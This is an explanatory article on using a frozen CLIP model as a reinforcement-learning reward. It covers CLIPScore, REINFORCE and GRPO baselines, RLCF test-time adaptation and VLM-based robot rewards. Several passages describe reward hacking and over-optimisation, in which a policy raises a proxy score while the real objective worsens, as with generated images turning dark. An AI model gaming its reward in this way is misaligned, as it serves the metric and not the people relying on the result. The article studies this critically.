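# Reinforcement learning with CLIP as a fixed reward model, and what happens when the scorer does not fit the task

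## CLIP, its score, and learning from a reward

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It takes an image and a piece of text and gives a score for how well they match. A photograph of a dog scores high with the words "a photo of a dog" and low with "a photo of a crane". In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. Researchers have used CLIP's score as the reward for training a second model, such as an image classifier, a captioner, an image generator or the controller of a simulated robot, while leaving CLIP itself unchanged. They do this mainly to avoid the expense of having people label images or rate outputs. The worry is that CLIP's score only approximates what people want, and training pushes the second model towards whatever raises the score,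 including outputs that CLIP mistakenly scores too high.

### Matching images and text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each one to limit the share of common subjects. The texts had accompanied the images online and were not written as labels.

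CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the two kinds of vector share one space, so that it makes sense to compare them. The comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a text vector $c$ and an image vector $v$:

$$\cos(c, v) = \frac{c \cdot v}{\|c\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

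Each training batch of $N$ pairs gives $N \times N$ combinations of an image and a text, of which $N$ are real pairs and $N^2 - N$ are mismatches. The training objective is called "contrastive" because it raises the cosine of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. CLIP learns to pick out the text that came with each image from all the texts in the batch, and the image that came with each text. With batches of 32,768, each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. The team had first tried to predict captions word by word, but gave that up as too slow. The contrastive objective depends only on whether an image and a text belong together, not on the quality of either.

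The same multiple-choice skill makes CLIP a classifier for categories on which nobody has trained it, a use known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image with all of them. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, then gives the prediction. Li, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *GRPO-TTA*, spell out the rule. With $v$ for the image vector and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for the vectors of the $K$ sentences, the probability of category $k$ is

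$$P(k \mid v) = \frac{e^{\cos(c_k,\, v)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{\cos(c_m,\, v)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match.

On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which learned from ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples. The wording of the sentences matters, since "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Putting the class name into "a photo of a …" added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added a further 3.5. Accuracy also varies a good deal by subject, and Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak on satellite images, tumour detection and counting objects.

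### CLIPScore

The score that most of this work uses as a reward began as a way of marking captions. The usual automatic metrics compare a machine's caption with reference captions that people have written for the same image, and count overlapping words or phrases. They mark down a correct caption that uses new words and reward a wrong one that uses familiar words. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, pointed out that people need no references: they look at the image and read the caption. Their metric has CLIP do the equivalent, with its parameters held fixed:

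$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

The constant 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read. In practice the cosines ranged from about 0 to about 0.4 and were never negative, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. The formula allows scores up to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes.

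CLIPScore did well on plain descriptions of photographs. On a set of captions that experts had graded from 1 to 4, its rank correlation with the grades was 51.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, a common metric that used four or five reference captions. Hessel and colleagues also collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, to rule out the possibility that CLIP had memorised the images. For each photograph, CLIPScore was used to pick the better of two machine captions, and it matched the human majority's choice in 86% of cases, compared with 93% agreement among the human raters.

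CLIPScore did badly where a good caption includes information that the picture cannot show. On news photographs, it gave the higher score to the caption that people preferred in 65% of cases, while METEOR, an older metric that uses reference captions, did so in 93%. CLIPScore also favours literal captions. When a plain caption was paired with a livelier one, people found the livelier one more engaging in 65% of pairs, but CLIPScore rated the plain one higher in 80%.

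These tests all used captions written by people or by captioning systems that had not been trained to raise their CLIP scores. A metric can rank such captions well and still give high scores to nonsense that no ordinary captioner produces. Hessel and colleagues left the use of CLIPScore as a reinforcement learning reward to future work, so their correlations are little evidence of how well it would work as one. CLIPScore is still used as a metric, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the measures for descriptions of traffic scenes.

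### Policies, rewards and baselines

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is best seen as a probability distribution over outputs, which are category names for a classifier, sentences for a captioner, and movements for a robot. A policy with parameters $\theta$ gives text $t$ for image $v$ with probability $P(t \mid v, \theta)$ and receives reward $R(t, v)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the expected reward.

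The obstacle is that choosing a word or a category is a discrete step, and calculus cannot pass through it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard way round, an algorithm called REINFORCE. The expected reward is a sum over outputs of probability times reward. If the reward does not depend on $\theta$, which a fixed scorer guarantees, only the probabilities change when $\theta$ does. And since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

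$$\nabla_\theta \sum_t P(t)\,R(t) = \sum_t P(t)\,R(t)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(t) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\left[R(t)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw some outputs, score each one, and move the parameters in the direction that makes each output more probable, in proportion to its reward. The scorer only needs to return a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as supervised learning in which the labels are the model's own actions, weighted by how good they turned out to be.

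Because CLIPScore is never negative, an update can make a wrong label more probable. For example, a policy might label a picture of a dog "dog" with probability 0.5, "wolf" with 0.3 and "cat" with 0.2, and the CLIPScores of these labels might be 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40. If the policy draws "cat", the reward is positive and the update makes "cat" more probable. Very many draws correct this, because "dog" is drawn more often and gets a higher reward each time, and the probabilities must add up to one, but a handful of draws may not.

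The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference score, and to use $R - b$, the advantage, in place of $R$. An output that scores below the baseline then becomes less probable. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log P(t)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_t P(t) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Williams proved this for any baseline that does not depend on the output drawn. The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a baseline close to the typical reward keeps the factor in front of each gradient small, which keeps single updates from being too large. A common baseline is the average score of the outputs in the same group. This breaks Williams's condition, because the average includes each output's own score, but it only multiplies the expected gradient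 by $(N-1)/N$ for a group of $N$ independent draws.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, use this group average as the baseline in reinforcement learning with CLIP feedback (RLCF), their method for adapting a model to a single test image. For classification, they take the model's top few predictions instead of drawing labels at random, so the baseline can change the direction of the update as well as reduce noise. Suppose that each of the three labels in the example counts once in the update. With raw CLIPScores, the softmax inputs for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" change by −0.175, +0.125 and +0.050 (times the learning rate), which lowers the input for the best label and raises it for the worst. Subtracting the average of 0.583 makes the changes +0.117, +0.067 and −0.183, which follow the order of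 the scores.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Many recent systems use a close relative of this scheme, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. The standard algorithm of the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes its baseline with a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same question (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and sets the advantage of output $i$ to

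$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates. A KL penalty grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the policy before training.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on one scale, but it discards information about how large the differences between scores were. The scores 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40 give advantages of about 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40. The scores 0.700, 0.699 and 0.694 give the same advantages, although their gaps are fifty times smaller and may be only noise in the scorer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it is a root cause of problems in training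 image generators, where a scorer often gives similar images nearly identical scores. Some researchers therefore leave out the division. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses such a variant and notes that, with one update per batch, it reduces to REINFORCE with the group average as baseline. RLCF's reward also has this form, whereas Li and colleagues apply the full GRPO formula to a reward built on CLIPScore.

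### Where the reward comes from

This algebra does not depend on where the reward comes from, but much else does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind many chatbots, people compare or rate outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict their judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an algorithm such as PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE then slowly updates the policy using the reward model's feedback. Such a reward model has at least learned from judgments of the quality its users care about, though developers must first collect those judgments.

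When a task has a definite answer, a program can check the model's answer against it. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. This method needs no judge, but it does need a correct answer, and an unlabelled photograph has none. Li and colleagues say they turned to CLIPScore for this reason.

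CLIP belongs to neither group. It is an off-the-shelf scorer: its makers trained it for another purpose, and the user takes it as it is. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, specified a task for a simulated robot with nothing more than the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", and used the cosine between that sentence and the rendered scene as the reward. The saving is obvious. But CLIP learned which texts accompany which pictures on the web, and its usefulness as a reward rests on the hope that this is close enough to the task. ("Scorer" and "reward model" are two names for the same role; either may stay frozen while the policy learns.)

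The general problem is that the score training maximises, called the proxy reward, can differ from what people want from the policy, called the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that fail to serve the true objective or harm it. Over-optimisation means training past the point where further gains in the proxy make the true objective worse. Wang and colleagues show a clear case with UnifiedReward, a model that grades generated images. Its scores rose steadily throughout training while the images grew unnaturally dark.

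Researchers disagree about how far a frozen scorer can avoid this. The optimistic view is that a good scorer is enough. Zhao and colleagues hold that CLIPScore can serve as the sole reward, even with a single test image to learn from, and Rocamonde and colleagues found CLIP-based rewards "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough" (a VLM, or vision-language model, is any model that handles images and text together). A more guarded view is that such results are right but conditional, since a frozen scorer is enough only where it is more accurate than the policy it trains, and only on the kinds of image and task that it ranks correctly. The pessimistic view is that any fixed scorer fails under enough optimisation, because its errors stay fixed while training keeps moving the policy towards them. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, similarly warns that the old reward model may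 no longer suffice to supervise the policy as training proceeds, and one version of the algorithm retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs.

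## The case for CLIP as a reward when adapting a model to new images

The best-developed case for the optimistic view is RLCF, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. RLCF is a form of test-time adaptation, meaning it updates a trained model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. People do this when the new inputs differ from the training data. For example, a classifier that does well on photographs may do badly on sketches of the same objects. If there are no labelled sketches to train it on, it can learn only from the sketch that has just arrived.

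### Test-time prompt tuning

RLCF builds on test-time prompt tuning (TPT) and was meant to replace it. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) starts with the phrase "a photo of a", which CLIP users put before each class name. TPT adjusts the vectors for these four words, starting over with each test image.

Since the image has no label, TPT aims for agreement instead. It makes 63 random crops of the image, adds the original, and has CLIP classify all 64 views. Some crops miss the object altogether, so TPT keeps only the 10% of views with the most confident predictions. It averages those predictions into a single distribution $\bar p$ and takes one gradient step to lower its entropy:

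$$H = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same share. Lowering the entropy of the average therefore pushes the predictions for the kept views towards one confident answer.

Shu and colleagues tested TPT on four image sets that share ImageNet's classes but look different. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong, ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newly collected photographs, ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches. TPT raised average accuracy on the four from 57.20% to 60.81% without labels.

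Minimising entropy can reinforce a mistake, because entropy does not depend on which class is correct. For a single view, a step that lowers entropy changes the softmax input of class $k$ in proportion to $p_k(\log p_k + H)$, which is always largest for the class that already has the highest probability. Suppose the image shows a dog, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "horse" 0.1. The changes are then +0.125, +0.011 and −0.136 (times the learning rate), so the gap between "cat" and "dog" widens. Averaging the predictions over crops corrects some mistakes, because the average may favour a different class from the full picture. But if the average also favours a wrong class, more steps only increase the model's confidence in that class.

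Zhao and colleagues ran TPT for up to five steps. Top-1 accuracy stayed about level, but top-5 accuracy fell below its value before adaptation. They describe the model as "blindly confident" and conclude that it needs outside feedback.

### The RLCF update

RLCF keeps TPT's views and its confidence filter, and replaces entropy with the score of a second CLIP model. In the main experiments the policy is CLIP-ViT-B/16 and the scorer is CLIP-ViT-L/14, a larger version that stays frozen. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

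1. Make 64 views and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
2. For each of these views, take the three classes that the policy finds most probable.
3. Compute the scorer's CLIPScore for each of the three class sentences and subtract the average of the three. The result is the reward.
4. Take a gradient step that makes classes with positive rewards more probable and classes with negative rewards less probable.
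5. Repeat until there have been three steps, classify the image, and put the original parameters back before the next image arrives.

Zhao and colleagues reset the parameters because what the model learns from one image may not hold for another. The reset also limits training to three small steps per image, which are unlikely to move the policy far towards the scorer's errors. We therefore cannot infer from RLCF's good results what would happen under long training against a fixed scorer.

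Suppose the scorer's cosines for the same picture of a dog are 0.28 for "dog", 0.24 for "cat" and 0.20 for "horse". Multiplying by 2.5 gives CLIPScores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Subtracting their average, 0.60, gives rewards of +0.10, 0 and −0.10. The table shows how the probabilities change when each candidate counts once per step and each reward is added directly to its class's softmax input.

| Class | CLIPScore | Reward | Probability at start | After 1 step | After 3 steps |
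|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.485 |
| cat | 0.60 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.449 |
| horse | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.067 |

After three steps "dog" overtakes "cat", where entropy minimisation would have favoured "cat".

The changes to the softmax inputs equal the rewards because the rewards add up to zero. For the softmax input $z_j$ of class $j$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j} \sum_k R_k \log P_k = R_j - P_j \sum_k R_k = R_j$$

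Classes outside the top three keep their inputs, and so does a class with a reward of zero. Their probabilities can still change, because all the probabilities must add up to one. Here "cat" becomes less probable because "dog" gains more than "horse" loses. If the policy had started with "horse" ahead of "dog", the first step would have made "cat" slightly more probable. In practice, updates change parameters that all classes share, so a step that raises "dog" may also raise "wolf".

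The three candidates can change from one step to the next. A negative reward lowers a class's probability, which may let another class into the top three, where the scorer can rate it. Zhao and colleagues show ImageNet-A images for which RLCF found the right class even though the policy had not ranked it in the top five.

Raising the number of candidates, $K$, improved top-five accuracy but not top-one accuracy. With five candidates, one may get a positive reward and the other four negative rewards. Zhao and colleagues suspect that lowering the probabilities of four classes at once has unpredictable effects on the other classes.

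RLCF needs at least two candidates, because it learns only from differences between their scores. Its reward is a candidate's CLIPScore minus the average over all candidates, so a lone candidate has a reward of exactly zero and the policy learns nothing from it. The RLCF paper also states that the method with $K = 1$ reduces to pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's own top prediction as the correct label and trains on it. This is true only if the average is not subtracted, because the positive CLIPScore then makes the top prediction more probable whatever it is.

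### What to tune and what to score with

There are two ways to change the policy. As in TPT, prompt tuning adjusts the four vectors before the class name, which changes the text vectors. Encoder tuning adjusts the image encoder's weights, which changes the image vector and leaves the text vectors unchanged.

Shu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 version of CLIP without the confidence filter and found that the prompt was the best part to tune and the image encoder was the worst. But when Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16 with the filter, entropy minimisation averaged 63.63% on the four shifted sets when it tuned the encoder and 60.81% when it tuned the prompt. RLCF also did better with the encoder. The earlier finding against tuning the encoder therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

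RLCF can use several scorers at once. Zhao and colleagues combined three CLIP models with weights of 10, 5 and 3, which they describe as based on human preference, and scaled the weights to add up to one. CLIP-ViT-L/14-336 has the highest weight, at 56% of the total. With encoder tuning, using the three models together raised average accuracy from 71.69% to 72.45%.

Another option, the momentum buffer, carries some learning from one image to the next. The buffer $\xi$ starts as a copy of the original parameters. After each image, the program mixes in the adapted parameters $\theta$:

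$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1 - m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.9998$, each image contributes one part in 5,000. After every 64 images, the buffer's contents become the new starting point. The buffer added only about 0.2 percentage points in classification and mostly did not improve captions. It also weakens the protection that resetting provides, because an error the scorer makes on many images can now build up.

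Zhao and colleagues give calibration as a reason to trust CLIP in this role. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, instead describe CLIP as usually overconfident. This disagreement matters less for RLCF than it may seem, because calibration is a property of class probabilities. RLCF's rewards are differences between cosine similarities, and they need to rank the candidates correctly.

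A well-calibrated scorer also doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated policy. In the example, the gap between the inputs for "dog" and "horse" grows by 0.2 at every step, no matter how confident the policy already is. The expected reward is highest when the best-scoring candidate has all the probability, and RLCF avoids that extreme only because it takes few steps.

### Accuracy on shifted images

The table gives the published results for ViT-B/16, with the scorer and an ensemble for comparison. The ensemble combines the predictions of the policy and the scorer without adaptation.

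| Method | What it tunes | Average of four shifted sets (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | nothing | 57.20 | 47.87 |
| TPT | prompt | 60.81 | 54.77 |
| Entropy minimisation, as in TPT | encoder | 63.63 | 61.62 |
| Pseudo-labelling | encoder | 63.80 | 62.15 |
| RLCF | prompt | 68.33 | 65.45 |
| RLCF | encoder | 71.69 | 73.71 |
| Ensemble of policy and scorer | nothing | 69.72 | 65.94 |
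| CLIP-ViT-L/14 (the scorer) | nothing | 69.97 | 68.82 |

RLCF with encoder tuning improved on the unadapted model by 14.5 points and on entropy minimisation by 8. These were large gains in 2024 for a method that used no labels. Much of the 8-point gap exists because RLCF has access to a larger and more accurate model, which the entropy method lacks.

With prompt tuning from the plain phrase "a photo of a", RLCF was less accurate than the scorer itself. It was more accurate, at 70.34%, when it started from a prompt learned by CoOp, an earlier method that uses 16 labelled ImageNet pictures per class. With encoder tuning, RLCF beat the scorer by 1.7 points without the CoOp prompt. It also beat the ensemble by 2 points, so pooling two models' predictions does not fully explain its advantage.

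That 1.7-point lead varies by dataset. RLCF beat the scorer by 4.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.0 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.8 on ImageNet-R, but trailed it by 0.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of RLCF's lead may come from the crops rather than the feedback, because the policy had 64 views of each picture, while the scorer's figure comes from ordinary classification. Crops also help most on ImageNet-A, where entropy minimisation gained nearly 14 points without a scorer.

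### Retrieval and captions

The same reward works for tasks other than classification, though what the policy proposes and which parts of it are trained must change. In retrieval, the query is a sentence and the answers are images, or the reverse. RLCF scores the policy's top results for the query and updates only the encoder that handles the query, so it doesn't have to recompute the vectors of thousands of stored items. It doesn't crop images, because a crop could remove something the caption mentions. It uses 12 to 20 candidates and eight steps, more than for classification.

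The usual measure is Recall@1, the percentage of queries for which the top result is right. Zhao and colleagues tested on MS-COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of photographs in which each photograph has five human-written captions. The table includes distillation, in which the policy learns to imitate the larger model.

| Method | COCO, text to image | COCO, image to text | Flickr30K, text to image | Flickr30K, image to text |
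|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-B/16, unadapted | 33.0 | 52.5 | 62.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 (the scorer) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 64.6 | 85.3 |
| RLCF | 37.3 | 59.1 | 67.1 | 87.3 |
| Distillation, 3 steps | 37.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 85.3 |
| Distillation, 5 steps | 34.6 | 53.7 | 61.4 | 83.1 |

RLCF beat its scorer in all four columns, and crops cannot explain the difference here. The choice of $K$, the number of candidates, involves a trade-off. On COCO's text-to-image task, six candidates gave a Recall@1 of 37.8%, but the share of queries with the right image in the top ten fell to 68.1%, slightly below the unadapted model's 68.9%. With 16 candidates, Recall@1 was 36.8% and the top-ten share was 72.5%.

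For captioning, the policies are CLIPCap and CapDec, two systems in which a small network called a projector turns CLIP's vector into input for a language model. RLCF updates the projector, taking four steps per image, and keeps the language model fixed. Beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps several of the most probable versions, produces ten candidate captions for CLIPCap and six for CapDec.

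Both systems had been trained on COCO, and Zhao and colleagues tested them on Flickr30K and on NoCaps, a set that includes objects absent from COCO. They measured quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with that of human-written captions. CLIPCap's score rose from 49.3 to 56.6 on Flickr30K, and from 54.6 to 63.8 on the NoCaps images that contain only new objects. CapDec gained 4.9 and 3.8 points on the same two sets of images, respectively. These gains are better evidence than a rise in CLIPScore would be, because CIDEr does not use CLIP and was not the training objective.

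Zhao and colleagues present this as a correction to Cho and colleagues, who in 2022 found CLIPScore unusable as the only reward for training a captioner. Zhao and colleagues credit their sampling and their baseline for the difference. It may matter as much that RLCF resets after four steps, while ordinary training takes many thousands, and that the language model supplying the grammar never changes.

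### Feedback or imitation

If a larger CLIP model is available, the obvious alternative to RLCF is knowledge distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues argue that RLCF is better because the teacher scores only the classes that the student proposes. Suppose a picture shows a dog, the student's top three classes are "dog", "horse" and "tree", and the teacher's are "cat", "dog" and "horse". Distillation pulls the student towards "cat". Under RLCF, "cat" gets no reward because the student didn't propose it, and the teacher ranks the correct answer, "dog", highest among the student's three classes.

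The example depends on the teacher's wrong answer being absent from the student's list. If the student's top three were "dog", "cat" and "horse", the scorer would give "cat" the highest reward, and RLCF too would push the student towards the wrong answer. The student might still answer "dog", but only if "dog" started far enough ahead to stay first after three training steps. The short list of candidates and the small amount of training therefore protect RLCF together. With longer training on the same list, the student would end up choosing the candidate that the scorer rewards most.

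The policy and the scorer can still do better together than either does alone, because the policy gives the scorer a short list to choose from. The scorer may choose correctly among three plausible classes even if it errs when choosing among 1,000. Letting it pick from the policy's top three without any training would show how much of the gain comes from the short list and how much from the gradient steps.

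RLCF did better than distillation on classification. With encoder tuning, RLCF averaged 71.69% on the four shifted sets, while distillation averaged 66.76%, below its teacher's 69.97%. In an early version of their work, Zhao and colleagues also claimed that distillation cannot combine the abilities of the two models as RLCF does, and cited RLCF's lead over its scorer as proof. Their retrieval results weaken that claim, because three steps of distillation beat the teacher on three of the four measures and equalled it on the other. Distillation also beat RLCF by 0.3 points on COCO text-to-image retrieval.

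Distillation then got worse between three steps and five, while RLCF ran for eight. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the student converging on the teacher and losing its own strengths as training continues. That cannot fully explain the result on Flickr30K's text-to-image task, where the student fell to 61.4, below both the teacher (64.6) and its own starting point (62.2). A student that was only becoming more like its teacher should not end up worse than both. The training may have become unstable. If so, different settings might have prevented the decline, and the five-step results are weak evidence about imitation in general.

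Zhao and colleagues also cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model for which learning from feedback generalised better than supervised fine-tuning. The analogy is loose, because that feedback came from a reward model trained on human preferences. Their remaining argument, which is much stronger, is that CLIP can score captions but cannot write them. A captioning model therefore has nothing to imitate, and a reward is the natural way to use CLIP for generating text. For classification and retrieval, imitation also works, though feedback did somewhat better in most of these tests.

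### Time and memory

The scorer adds little to the time and memory that tuning needs. Zhao and colleagues found that three steps of encoder tuning on ImageNet-A took 0.415 seconds and 10.8 GB of memory per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 0.384 seconds and 8.8 GB for entropy minimisation. The scorer's class sentences never change, so it can encode them once and then process only the image.

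Prompt tuning takes more time and memory when there are many classes, because every change to the prompt changes all the class sentences. On ImageNet-V2, with 1,000 classes, three steps took 1.08 seconds and used 19.8 GB of memory, about twice as much of each as encoder tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning with CLIP Feedback*, the method's code page, mzhaoshuai (2024) asks for more than 16 GB of memory for prompt tuning with 1,000 classes, but says a 16 GB card should be enough for encoder tuning.

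Most of the running time comes from adapting to each image at all. Liang and colleagues timed plain CLIP at 8 minutes for the whole ImageNet test set and TPT at 10 hours. Anyone who runs RLCF has also loaded the larger CLIP model that serves as its scorer, and could use that model's answers directly. For classification, the practical benefit of RLCF is therefore the 1.7 points by which it beat the scorer, rather than the 14.5 points by which it beat the smaller model.

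### Later uses and rivals

In 2026, Zhou, Zhang and Xu's *Duplex Rewards Optimization for Test-Time Composed Image Retrieval* applied RLCF to a new task, composed image retrieval, in which the query is a picture plus a requested change. An example is a photograph of dogs with a request for one more puppy and a grassy background. The top candidates under RLCF tended to resemble the photograph but lack the requested changes. Zhou and colleagues also call the frozen scorer "conservative" because it cannot adjust to the data at hand and may pass on its biases.

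They made two main changes. First, to get better candidates, they hide some words of the request and score each image again. If an image scores just as well without those words, it probably matches only the photograph, so they make it unlikely to be sampled. Second, they add another reward, which the model being adapted computes in the same way. Their baseline for each candidate is the average score of the others, which gives the same rewards as RLCF's baseline, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$. In the example with the dog, the rewards would be +0.15, 0 and −0.15.

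Their experiments give an outside comparison of feedback and distillation, with the same policy and the same larger model:

| Method | FashionIQ, Recall@10 | CIRR, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| TENT (entropy minimisation) | 21.80 | 23.97 |
| Distillation | 23.02 | 23.80 |
| RLCF | 24.44 | 24.54 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 26.62 | 27.91 |

FashionIQ contains images of clothing, and CIRR contains images of everyday scenes. RLCF again outperformed distillation, but by 1.4 and 0.7 points, far less than in classification. On CIRR it was only slightly better than a method that uses no scorer.

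The results partly support the criticism that a frozen scorer is too conservative. Without the model's own reward, the new method's results fell to 25.67 and 26.21. But without the frozen scorer's reward they fell further, to 23.42 and 25.86, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a model reinforcing its own flaws. Returning to RLCF's way of choosing candidates lowered the results by 1.7 and 1.9 points, more than removing the model's own reward did. On this task, the choice of candidates to score mattered at least as much as whether the scorer was frozen.

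Other researchers have tried to do without a larger scorer. ReTA, Liang and colleagues' method, stores up to three confident examples per class from images it has already seen and compares new images with them. Low entropy doesn't reliably indicate a correct prediction, so ReTA also checks each prediction against those made with three different text descriptions of each class. If two of the three agree with the original prediction, ReTA raises the measured entropy by about 40%, which makes the image more likely to be removed from the store.

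With ViT-B/16 alone, ReTA averaged 66.07% on the four shifted sets. This is well below RLCF's 71.69%, but above the 64.12% RLCF reached when its scorer was no larger than the policy and it tuned only the prompt. However, ReTA learns from the whole stream of test images, while RLCF normally discards what it learned from each one. ReTA took 2 hours 38 minutes on ImageNet, much less than TPT.

*Bidirectional Prototype-Reward co-Evolution for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a reward that changes during adaptation instead of a fixed one. It keeps a prototype, a typical feature vector, for each class. The rewards help determine how new images change the prototypes, which in turn refine the rewards.

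## The case for CLIP as a reward for agents and robots

RLCF takes three small steps on each image and then starts over. A robot's policy takes millions of steps against the same scorer, so success there is stronger evidence that a frozen scorer can serve as a reward. It would also save more work. To reward a simulated robot for kneeling, a programmer would normally write a formula for the height of the knees, the angle of the torso and so on, and then correct it each time the robot learned to score well without kneeling. The optimistic view is that one sentence and a frozen VLM can replace that formula. Rocamonde and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method they call VLM-RM.

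### From a sentence to a reward

The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the task sentence and an image of the current state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from it. The humanoid robot learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. A frozen scorer suits SAC well because the stored rewards never go out of date. Each reward depends on a single image, so the sentence has to describe something a still image can show, such as a pose.

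The cosine also depends on things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional refinement, goal-baseline regularisation. The user adds a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the vectors of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length one, and let $L$ be the straight line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

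$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L s$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. When $\alpha = 0$ the projection drops out and the plain cosine remains:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|s - g\|^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\,s \cdot g + 1) = s \cdot g$$

To see what a higher $\alpha$ does, we can split $s$ into its projection and a remainder $s_\perp$ at right angles to the line. The formula becomes

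$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\text{proj}_L s - g\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\,\|s_\perp\|^2$$

so $\alpha$ affects only the last term. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the remainder counts for a quarter of what it did, and at $\alpha = 1$ it no longer counts at all. The image then affects the reward only through $s \cdot g - s \cdot b$, which is how much better the goal sentence fits than the baseline sentence.

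Suppose an image of a kneeling robot has a cosine of 0.28 with the goal and 0.25 with the baseline, and an image of a standing robot has 0.25 with both. If a darker floor lowers both of the kneeling robot's cosines by 0.03, its plain reward falls to 0.25, the same as for standing. At $\alpha = 1$, the darker floor doesn't change the kneeling robot's reward. If the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, kneeling earns 0.988 on either floor and standing earns 0.975.

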